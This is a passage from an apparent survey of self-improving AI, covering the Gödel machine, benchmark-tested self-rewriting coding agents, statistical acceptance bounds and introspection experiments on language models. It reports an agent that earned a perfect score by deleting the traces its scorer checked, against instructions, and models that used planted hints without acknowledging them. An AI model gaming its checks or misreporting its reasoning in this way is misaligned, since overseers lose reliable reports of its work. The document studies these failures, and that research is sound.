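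These properties concern beliefs in the long run, so they do not show that an agent will choose a good successor at any particular time. The published algorithm is also far too slow to use. A Gödel machine would need a different acceptance test to benefit, because its present rule requires a proof of the target theorem, however probable the theorem is.

According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but did not show that such agents tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a policy for all the observations it might make, then follows that policy instead of deciding afresh after each observation.

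The earlier deterrence example shows why being updateless can help an agent avoid rewriting itself. A visible commitment to retaliate made an attack less likely, but once an attack had happened, retaliating would only add to the loss. An agent that decides afresh at that point would not retaliate, so beforehand it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that would. An updateless agent can adopt from the start a policy of retaliating if attacked, so it doesn't need the rewrite.

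An expected gain is still much weaker than a guarantee. A successor that is 99.9% reliable may be worth building, but Yudkowsky wants goals to survive a billion rewrites, which requires something closer to proof.

### What the obstacle costs the Gödel machine

This research took its model of an agent that acts on proofs from the Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares described their own architecture as "very similar" to it, took the term "target theorem" from Schmidhuber, and discussed whether their results carry over to his machine. The research question owes more to Yudkowsky, who had been asking since 2008 for guarantees that would last through many rewrites. Demski and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's 2013 draft with Herreshoff for the earlier work on tiling. Schmidhuber had discussed undecidability using the theorems of Gödel, Rice and Blum, but not Löb's.

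In the terms of their model, Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to remain the same kind of agent. They found two difficulties:

- If the machine wants to rewrite itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it can't prove that the new machine is consistent. It could accept only successors with weaker axioms, which they thought undesirable.
- The machine also can't prove that its present axioms are consistent. If they aren't, the fallback machine might find a proof that uses the contradiction and so happen to adopt the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so they argued that it can't prove any rewrite strictly better than its fallback.

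Neither difficulty contradicts the Global Optimality Theorem, because the theorem assumes from outside the machine that the axioms are consistent. A person who believes the axioms can still conclude that every rewrite the machine carries out will be good. The difficulties make the machine miss useful rewrites but do not lead it to accept harmful ones.

The second argument is too strong as a general claim. Suppose the machine can earn at most 1 unit of reward per step, it has 1,000 steps left, and pressing a lever earns 1 unit every time. A program that starts pressing now earns 1,000 units. If the machine goes one step without pressing, it can earn at most 999, whatever its later rewrites do. The machine can therefore prove that switching is strictly better without knowing whether its axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber's example of a machine that abandons a long set-up phase to press a lever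 can work this way, provided the axioms include the limit on reward.

### Whether a pure speedup escapes

The target theorem has an advantage over a test of absolute safety because it compares two futures, and doubts about the axioms can apply equally to both. An agent that must prove its successor safe can't approve even an exact copy of itself. Under the target theorem, if the new code is an exact copy of the old and switching takes no time, the two futures are the same, so the machine can prove them equal in value without proving anything about consistency.

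With the faster list search, the searcher's later discoveries and mistakes cancel out of the comparison if the machine can prove that the searcher will make the same ones in the new code. If a false proof were going to ruin the machine at step 1.9 × 10⁹, the old code would lose the job, because it would not have finished until step 2 × 10⁹. The new code would already have finished at about step 1.82 × 10⁹.

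The cancellation is incomplete. Proof techniques can read the changed routine and may behave differently as a result. The old code could also do better if the searcher were about to find a program that finishes the job almost at once, because installing the new code would delay that discovery. The machine has to exclude such cases, perhaps by simulating the search for a short time or by proving that no program could finish so quickly. This may be difficult, but it doesn't require the machine to prove that everything its axioms imply is true. A speedup of the problem solver can therefore avoid the obstacle to the extent that the machine can match the two futures.

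A speedup of the proof searcher, Schmidhuber's own example, is less likely to escape the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. Suppose the machine earns 1 unit per step and has 1,000 steps left. If its axioms hide a contradiction, the searcher might prove a false target theorem after 600 steps and install a program that earns nothing. A searcher twice as fast would reach the same proof after 300 steps, so the machine would earn 300 fewer units. To justify the speedup, the machine has to prove that what the faster searcher finds will do more good than harm. The obvious argument is that the target theorems it proves will be true, but by Löb's theorem the machine can't establish that in general.

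Because the machine has a limited life, it could in principle run the search in advance for any fixed number of steps and check that no false target theorem appears. But that takes about as long as the search it is trying to speed up. A general argument covering searches of every length would save time, but mathematicians have proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and time, so limited resources do not by themselves remove the obstacle. The obstacle matters most for rewrites that would make the machine better at improving itself.

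### Whether the relaxed rule permits endless postponement

Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem accepts a rewrite that is at least as good as carrying on, which might seem to invite the procrastination paradox. Suppose the machine's current code will press a button at the next step, and a proposed rewrite would postpone the press. If pressing the button is worth 1 unit no matter when it happens, the rewrite can never be strictly better, so the original rule rejects it. The relaxed rule accepts it if the machine can prove that it will still press the button.

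A machine whose axioms are true can't go on postponing forever. The theorem behind the first postponement implied that the machine would eventually press the button. If it never did, that theorem would be false, and true axioms can't imply a false theorem. Schmidhuber's machine also stops at a last step T, so it can postpone only a finite number of times.

The relaxed rule permits long delays, which can be harmful if the axioms omit a small risk. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps and postpones pressing the button until the last one. If its hardware has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing at each step, there is about a 10% chance that it fails before pressing the button. If the axioms included this risk, waiting would lower the machine's calculated expected utility, and it could not prove the postponement harmless.

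### Schmidhuber's reply about later rewrites

One worry is that a rewrite could lead to destructive changes later. Schmidhuber replied that the target theorem already covers later changes, so all meta-levels collapse into one. He is right about what the theorem means. If the axioms are true, a rewrite that has passed the test can't lead to losses that outweigh its gains.

But collapsing the levels puts all the difficulty into one theorem. A design with separate levels could prove something modest about the next step and leave the rest to a fixed checker. The Gödel machine has to prove a comparison that covers everything its later versions might do, including changes to how they judge proofs. Schmidhuber's reply applies only once the machine has such a proof, and Löb's theorem limits the arguments it could use to find one. On undecidability, he replies that the machine ignores improvements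 it can't prove useful. That covers this case too, but it concedes that the machine may ignore a useful new proof searcher, even if the machine's designers, who believe the axioms, can see that it would be better.

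## Coding agents that test their own rewrites

A program can test its successor on sample tasks instead of proving that the successor reasons soundly, which avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. Several recent coding agents work this way. A coding agent is a language model that can read, write and run code through a scaffold, the ordinary program code that supplies the model's prompts, tools and control flow. The agent rewrites the scaffold, and the new version's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically scored tasks, determines whether the rewrite is accepted. The language model usually stays the same because training a new one takes far more computation than editing a few files.

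### STOP and Gödel Agent

The *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) by Eric Zelikman and colleagues starts with an "improver". This is a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best. Since the improver is a program too, STOP applies it to its own code:

I_t = I_(t−1)( û, I_(t−1), L )

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the score for improvers. An improver gets a high û if it produces good solutions to ordinary tasks. û does not directly measure how good an improver is at improving itself, but Zelikman and colleagues relied on the intuition that an improver that does well on ordinary tasks is likely to be good at this too.

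Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues presented in 2025, is a single program that both solves tasks and rewrites itself. It changes its own code in memory while it runs, a technique called monkey patching, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists Gödel Agent as the first self-referential agent built on a language model and inspired by the Gödel machine.

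### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A program that always builds on its latest version can get stuck after a bad change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore kept an archive of earlier agents. Their first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. From there the search repeated four steps:

1. **Choice of parent.** The search draws an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
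2. **Self-edit.** A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code.
3. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two goes on to another 140.
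4. **Archive.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The search discards all others.

The odds in the first step are proportional to a weight w:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent has solved, and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the search is nearly three times as likely to pick it as the first.

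A rewrite enters the archive if it leaves the agent able to edit code, even if it does not raise the score. The score affects how often the search builds on it. The success-story algorithm would have undone many of these changes. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their parents.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects that an agent solves by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. Over 80 rounds the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of that difference is probably luck, because the search picked its best agent by its results on a small sample, which favours agents that happened to do well there.

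The changes were ordinary engineering. The agents could now view part of a file and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them. Another change made the agent try again if its answer altered only test files. The best agent solved almost as many of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks as OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51.0%.

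Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which of them mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the search made almost no progress. The second row is relevant to recursive self-improvement because the program that makes the edits never improves. That version scored 11 points lower than the complete method on SWE-bench, and only 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3%. Improved agents were therefore better at producing working successors. Three repeats of the complete method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point gap on that benchmark is unlikely to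 be due to chance alone.

These results provide little information about individual edits. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that gains at the end of a run do not show whether an edit addressed the failure that prompted it. An agent might study a failed task, add a generally useful tool and still fail that task.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. If roughly 41 of the 80 new agents were tested on that many tasks, those tests cost about $14,000, nearly two-thirds of the total. The versions without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each.

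The improvements carried over unevenly to other models and benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues took the best SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead. It solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the original scaffold with the same new model solved 19.0%. The agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which it had never attempted during the search. But the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the Polyglot scores of the two Claude models by only 1.2 or 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues took the results for both agents as evidence that the gains are general. The SWE-bench agent's results support that well, but the small increases with the Claude models suggest that much of the Polyglot gain depended on o3-mini.

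### A higher score without the ability

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented false claims by the language model, which sometimes said it had used a tool when it had not. One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the traces that the scoring program looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and the false claims remained. The best agent that did not use such a shortcut reached 1.67.

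The delivery robot that bridges its sensor wires makes the same kind of gain. Hiding the scoring program helped somewhat, since agents found such shortcuts more often when they could read it. But the acceptance test ranked the wrong one of the two agents first, and people found the problem by reading the code.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and saw no sign that agents had memorized the hidden tests. The gains on other models and benchmarks are also evidence against memorization, because memorized answers to one set of tasks would not help with another.

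### The list search on a benchmark

Suppose an agent's scaffold contains the slow list search, and each benchmark task is a job of 10⁹ steps. The faster routine shortens every job by 15%. If the benchmark counts only solved tasks, the speedup can improve the score only on tasks where the old agent ran out of time. If that happens in 2 tasks out of 100, the speedup might raise the agent's true success rate from 50% to 52%. On a 60-task test, that is about one extra solved task, but chance alone typically shifts the result by about four, so the benchmark will usually fail to reveal the improvement.

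Testing may also miss a fault. Suppose the new routine is a binary search that returns the wrong entry when two entries share a name, and this makes one task in 1,000 fail. The agent has a 94% chance of completing 60 tasks without encountering the fault, and an 82% chance of completing 200. A target theorem for the same routine would have to cover duplicate names or rely on an axiom that they never occur.

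Scoring the number of steps as well would make the 15% saving obvious after a few runs. But then an agent could also improve its score by searching less thoroughly, as long as the tests did not catch the resulting errors.

Running 60 jobs with the new routine as a test takes 5.1 × 10¹⁰ steps. Each later job saves 1.5 × 10⁸ steps, so it takes 340 later jobs to recover the steps spent on the test. That makes the test worthwhile for a coding agent that thousands of people will use, but not for a machine with a single job to finish. Benchmark testing also assumes that trials can be repeated, whereas a Gödel machine runs only once.

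### Faults in the benchmark itself

Zhang and colleagues described every task in SWE-bench Verified as solvable, and chose the set because people had filtered its tasks. OpenAI published the set in 2024 and released an audit of it on 23 February 2026. The research organization Epoch AI describes the findings in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), as does the news site The Decoder. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

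At least 82 of the 500 tasks are therefore faulty. Learning to write correct code does not raise an agent's score on these tasks, but guessing what the faulty tests require can. Problems the model saw in training instead inflate the score, because the model may reproduce a memorized solution that it could not have worked out.

Faulty tasks lower a self-improving agent's maximum score, and they can also misdirect its edits, because the Darwin Gödel Machine takes ideas for the next edit from failed tasks. As the agent improves, faulty tests cause a larger share of its failures, so the search more often tries to fix problems the agent doesn't have. Suppose 33 of the 200 tasks are faulty, the same share as in the full set, and no agent ever passes them. Faulty tests then cause about a fifth of the failures when an agent solves 20% of the tasks, a third when it solves 50%, and more than four-fifths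 when it solves 80%.

A false axiom misleads a Gödel machine in a similar way. Faulty benchmark tests are easier to find because people can compare them with the problem descriptions, but SWE-bench Verified had been widely used for about a year and a half before this audit appeared.

### Rating an agent by its descendants

Even a sound benchmark measures only how well an agent solves tasks now. Zhang and colleagues assumed that better coding also means better self-modification, since modifying an agent is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) questioned this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, where they found a mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and their metaproductivity, or potential for self-improvement. An agent with a high score may produce poor successors, and the best agent may descend from one with a lower score.

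Their remedy is to rate an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, who built on this method, give the measure as

CMP(a) = S / (S + F)

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. S is the number of tasks that agent a and its descendants have solved between them, and F is the number they have failed. Consider two agents with two children each, all tested on 60 tasks:

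| | Agent | First child | Second child | CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 solved | 24 solved | 18 solved | 72/180 = 40% |
| B | 24 solved | 33 solved | 36 solved | 93/180 = 52% |

A search that looks only at each agent's own score is more likely to build on A, even though A's children are getting worse, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to build on B. For each agent, the machine draws a random CMP value from the range that the results so far make plausible, then builds on the agent with the highest draw. It does this instead of taking the agent with the highest estimated CMP because an estimate based on few tests may be wrong, and the random draw gives agents with little evidence a chance of being chosen.

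Schmidhuber is one of Wang's co-authors, and CMP resembles his success-story algorithm, which also credits early changes with later reward. Like the Gödel machine's target theorem, CMP takes later rewrites into account. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, access to every agent's true CMP would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine.

Those true values are unknown because they depend on descendants that do not exist yet. The search estimates them from agents it has already built and tested, so a new agent has no record except its own score. The pooled rate also counts every failed experiment against its ancestor, although the search needs only one excellent descendant. In a Gödel machine, a target theorem would establish the value of a rewrite before the machine had tried any of its consequences. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also takes later rewrites into account, but it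 evaluates them by building and testing the resulting agents.

### Evaluators that improve along with the agents

Some work, such as writing scientific papers, has no benchmark and can't be scored by running tests, but a language model can review it. If the reviewer never changes, agents that evolve under it may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Iacob and colleagues therefore let the reviewers evolve too.

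The search runs in periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents. Meanwhile, the search breeds rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers with recorded decisions to accept or reject them. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on these examples. After a replacement, the search erases every grade that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing grades from a lenient and a strict reviewer would not rank agents fairly.

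The replacement rule comes with a modest guarantee. If every evaluator's estimated score lies within η of its true score on the fixed examples, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

where Q is the true score. With estimates accurate to within 2 points, a replacement can lower the evaluator's true score by at most 4 points. The guarantee covers the evaluators and does not extend to the agents that they grade.

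Iacob and colleagues used an evolving code reviewer as a second signal alongside the tests that already exist in programming. They ran the language model GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks. At low reasoning effort, the model passed 68.8% of held-out tasks with a plain scaffold, 75.0% with the best scaffold from a search with fixed evaluators, and 82.1% with their evolved scaffold. At high effort, it passed 83.0% with the plain scaffold and 85.7% with theirs. The gain over the plain scaffold thus fell from about 13 points to less than 3, which suggests that much of the gain at low effort replaced thinking the model could have done itself.

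For paper writing, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer from the fixed-evaluator search. All four accepted more of the evolved writer's papers, including two reviewers that did not come from searches by Iacob and colleagues. No human reviewer read the papers, so the result shows that the writer got better at producing papers that language models accept. Such reviewers can favour machine-written text, and one accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates. It agreed with the recorded decisions in 80% of cases, somewhat less often than the most accurate of the lenient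 reviewers.

The gains were weakest for mathematical proofs. The evolved prover had the highest average grade, 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a prover designed by people. However, one grader on the panel came from the same search as the evolved prover. Without that grader, the averages are 4.03 and 4.08, a negligible difference given their margins of error.

The fixed examples play a role similar to that of the current utility function in a Gödel machine, which is used to judge any proposal to replace it. This kind of search can correct a poor evaluator, but it cannot detect errors in the known answers.

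### Statistical bounds in place of proof

Benchmark scores vary by chance, so a search that tries enough rewrites will eventually accept one that scored well only by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits this risk by bounding the probability that the system ever accepts a change that does not improve its expected score on a specified evaluation.

Let U be the expected score on tasks drawn from a fixed distribution, and call a change false if U is no higher for the new version than for the old. Before test k, the system sets a risk α_k, the largest acceptable chance of passing a false change in that test. If all the risks together add up to at most δ, then

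P(the system ever accepts a false change) ≤ δ

The proof adds up the risks of the separate tests, because the chance that at least one goes wrong is never more than their sum. Failed attempts count towards this total too. One suitable choice for the risk of the kth test is α_k = δ/(k(k+1)). With δ at 5%, the first test may have a risk of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

The bound holds only if the system fixes the new version and the test rules before seeing the results, and draws fresh samples each time. The rewrites must also be unable to access the testing code. Schmidhuber's probabilistic Gödel machine also tolerates error, but it derives its probabilities from axioms rather than from repeated trials, as this system does.

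Wu and colleagues also give a number of paired trials n that is enough for one simple test to detect a real improvement of size μ with probability at least 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) · ( √ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β) )²

To have a 90% chance of confirming an improvement of 30 percentage points, the first test needs about 260 trials. For an improvement of 5 points, it needs about 9,500. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of $350 for 60 tasks, running the new agent 9,500 times would cost about $55,000, more than twice as much as the entire search. More efficient tests exist, but most single edits to a scaffold bring small gains, which are the most expensive to confirm.

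By the same formula, the number of trials required grows slowly, and the billionth candidate needs less than six times as many as the first. The requirement still grows without limit, and Wu and colleagues proved that if the strength of evidence from each test is capped, the expected number of accepted changes is finite even if the agent runs forever.

In one experiment, programs adjusted the settings of a numerical method in 2,000 runs. When they accepted any change that looked good in a quick screen, 76.5% of the runs included at least one false change. With the lifetime bound, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many trials. A simpler rule that allowed each test a 5% risk, with no lifetime limit, also made no errors and needed fewer trials. In another experiment, an image classifier first gained 11.9 percentage points from a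 lower learning rate, and the system accepted the change. The next candidate looked 0.43 points better during development but was 0.02 points worse on 25,000 fresh trials, so the system kept the old version. Neither experiment involved a program that rewrote its own code.

The bound does not limit how much harm a false change does. It does not guarantee that the system will find improvements, and unlike the target theorem, it does not compare making a change with continuing the search. It also does not cover properties that the score leaves out, so a rewrite that damaged an agent's goals but raised its test results would count as an improvement. Such a system would not correct the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, and it would certify every change that exploited them.

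Wu and colleagues cite two designs from 2026, SEA and Safe Harness, that also attach statistical guarantees to agents' changes. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) addresses the separate danger that a system free to change how it learns may stop generalizing to new cases.

### What the agents took from the Gödel machine

Self-reference is the clearest feature these agents inherit from earlier self-rewriting designs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that solves the tasks also edits itself, and its edits make later edits more likely to work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, still class virtually all current self-improving agents as weak on Yampolskiy's scale, where "strong" systems improve their own ability to improve. They argue that no deployed system has convincingly done so. Their view is reasonable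 if the language model counts as the improver, since it supplies most of the intelligence and does not change. It fits the Darwin experiments less well, because keeping the editing agent unchanged lowered the score by 11 points.

The rest of the system is much less open to change than Schmidhuber's. A Gödel machine may rewrite its proof searcher and even its target theorem, whereas Zhang and colleagues fixed the benchmark, the archive and the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets agents change the step that turns their failures into instructions for the next edit, which people had written by hand for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Even the Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its scoring program fixed.

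None of these systems requires a proof before accepting a rewrite, so none can guarantee that an accepted rewrite is worth more than further search. The later designs recover parts of that guarantee. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates the value of future rewrites, and the Statistical Gödel Machine limits the risk of error on a much narrower claim. The Darwin Gödel Machine's method is closer to Schmidhuber's 1987 evolutionary design than to the Gödel machine.

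These agents can do without proof because a failed rewrite does little harm. Each new agent is a copy that runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot damage its parent. Nearly half of the agents in the main Darwin run could not edit code, and the search deleted them and went back to the archive.

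## Self-understanding in systems built on language models

A coding agent that tests copies of itself can recover from a bad rewrite without knowing why it was bad, whereas a seed AI was meant to know why. How much of this knowledge present systems have varies by part of the system. The scaffold around a language model and the programs that train the model are ordinary source code, which both people and models can read. The model itself consists of weights, billions of numbers that were set by training and that no programmer wrote for a purpose. While it runs, the model also computes temporary values, called activations, from the weights and the input text.

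People have a similar gap in their self-knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2002 that you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus storing the memory. A mature seed AI would close the gap by linking its knowledge of its own thinking to the code that implements that thinking. To do the same, a system built on a language model would need to be able to redesign its source code, report on its activations, and understand what its weights compute.

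### Redesigning the code around a model

Models are strongest at the first of these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives detailed, self-reported figures on the company's use of Claude models to develop new ones. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the latest model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

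One of its tests resembles the list search. Each new model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. How much such a speedup helps a larger job depends on how much of the job it covers. If only the list search ran 52 times faster, the whole job would run about 1.4 times faster, because the search takes up 30% of the running time.

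These models can evidently do more than an optimizing compiler, which puts them beyond the first of Yudkowsky's four stages of self-understanding. But in the test, Claude repeatedly rewrites the code, runs it and times it, and the fixed checks determine whether the result counts, so the choice of which changes to keep doesn't rely on understanding.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry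 over cleanly to full-size models.

### Who chooses the improvements

Yudkowsky's "Levels of Organization" follows AI development only up to a point where the programmers still contribute slightly more than the AI. Anthropic has passed that point in lines of code, since Claude writes at least four for every one written by a person, but not in choosing goals. Anthropic reported that people supply the goals and that Claude still falls well short of them in judging which goals to pursue. This fits the stage in Yudkowsky's scheme where the AI can always find something to improve but only its programmers can open up new kinds of improvement.

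Anthropic found signs that Claude's judgement is getting better. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these figures show a trend across models but don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

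The division of labour limits how much faster research can go. If choosing directions makes up 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 7 times faster. Even if the other 95% took no time, research could go at most 20 times faster. To exceed that limit, the AI would have to take over some of the choosing.

Claude helps write the code that trains its successors. If we treat Anthropic and Claude together as the improver, this is strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, because the improver gets better from one generation to the next. People still decide what to train, so Claude is not yet a program redesigning itself. An engineer or a model can also make training faster without knowing how the resulting weights work.

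### Asking a model about its own activations

A model's statements about its own thinking are weak evidence, since it has read many descriptions of thinking and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore changed the activations and asked the model whether it noticed. The method works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations as it reads "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same request with other words. The difference is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept of bread.
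2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers.

A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

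Lindsey also inserted the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it did not belong, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but if Lindsey had first injected the vector for "bread" into its activations, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Claude was apparently consulting its earlier activations, so someone who alters them can make it claim an intention it never formed.

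Other researchers have repeated or varied the experiment on models whose weights are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) asked a smaller model about injections into earlier parts of a conversation. The model's detection rate rose steeply when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text and asked the model which position it was, or whether there was no injection. The study scored only the first word of the answer, so the model could not use its own output as a clue.

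| Experiment | Model | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Detects and names: about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Detects: up to 53.9%; names: up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Detects: up to 31.7%; names: up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen-32B | Detects: 0.3%, or 39.9% with the document | 0.6 points higher with the document |
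| Zou and colleagues | Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights | Finds the position: 44% to 66% (chance is 10%) | 11% to 37% |

Most of these rates describe favourable conditions. Lindsey reported results for the best layer and strength, and Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately in preliminary trials. Some of the samples without injections are also small. A model with a 5% false-alarm rate would still have about a one-in-five chance of giving no false alarms in 30 trials.

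### An alarm that does not identify the fault

Models detect an injection much more often than they can name it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, 75% of its guesses were "apple". If detection depended on recognizing the concept, wrong guesses should be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models sense that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Some detections may not be genuine. At one of the better settings, injections also led Qwen to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

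Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish a change in their activations from a strange prompt. On some trials they injected nothing and instead told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported injections on these trials too. Even with "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not separate the two cases. Singh and colleagues pointed out that a simple rule that reports tampering whenever an activation is unusually large could pass Lindsey's test without representing anything about the model's thoughts. Zou and colleagues replied that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change itself.

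For self-improvement, what a program could do with this ability matters more than what we call it. To repair a fault, a program must know not only that the fault exists but also where it is and what the faulty part is for. Zou's models could often locate the change as well as detect it, though they had only ten places to choose from and gave many false alarms.

Training strongly affects these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect injections to the later stages of training. Before chat training, Gemma3-27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Training the model to prefer some answers over others removed the false alarms while keeping some true detections. Models also learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from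 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Low detection rates may therefore be partly due to training that makes models less likely to report what they detect.

### Knowing what the weights compute

A self-report is most useful if the model knows something about itself that an outside observer does not. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) recounts that Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model trained to predict it. Singh and colleagues noted that the model might simply be working out its answer and describing it, which would not require knowing how it reached that answer. Other tests found no advantage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that models are no better at predicting the setting that controls the randomness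 of their own output than at predicting the same setting for other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. It also describes tests in which models used hints that researchers had planted in a prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. A model's explanation of its own rewrite may likewise leave out the real reason.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a more direct approach, in which a model learns from examples to explain its internal features and procedures. The researchers report that a model explains itself better than other models can, and that learning to do so takes less than 1% of the training data that a simple baseline method needs. But training changes the model, so its explanations describe the model as it was before training. A self-rewriting program would have the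 same problem after every change to its weights.

So far, researchers can explain these mechanisms better than the models can. Zou and colleagues traced the choice among ten positions largely to one or two attention heads, small components that draw information from other parts of the text. They found the heads by replacing the output of one head at a time and observing how the answer changed. These heads play a role somewhat like the list search, but a model that reports the right position can't identify which heads selected it. An agent with the right tools could run the same experiments on a copy of itself. It would be studying its weights as an outside researcher does, but this would still give a seed AI the knowledge it needs.

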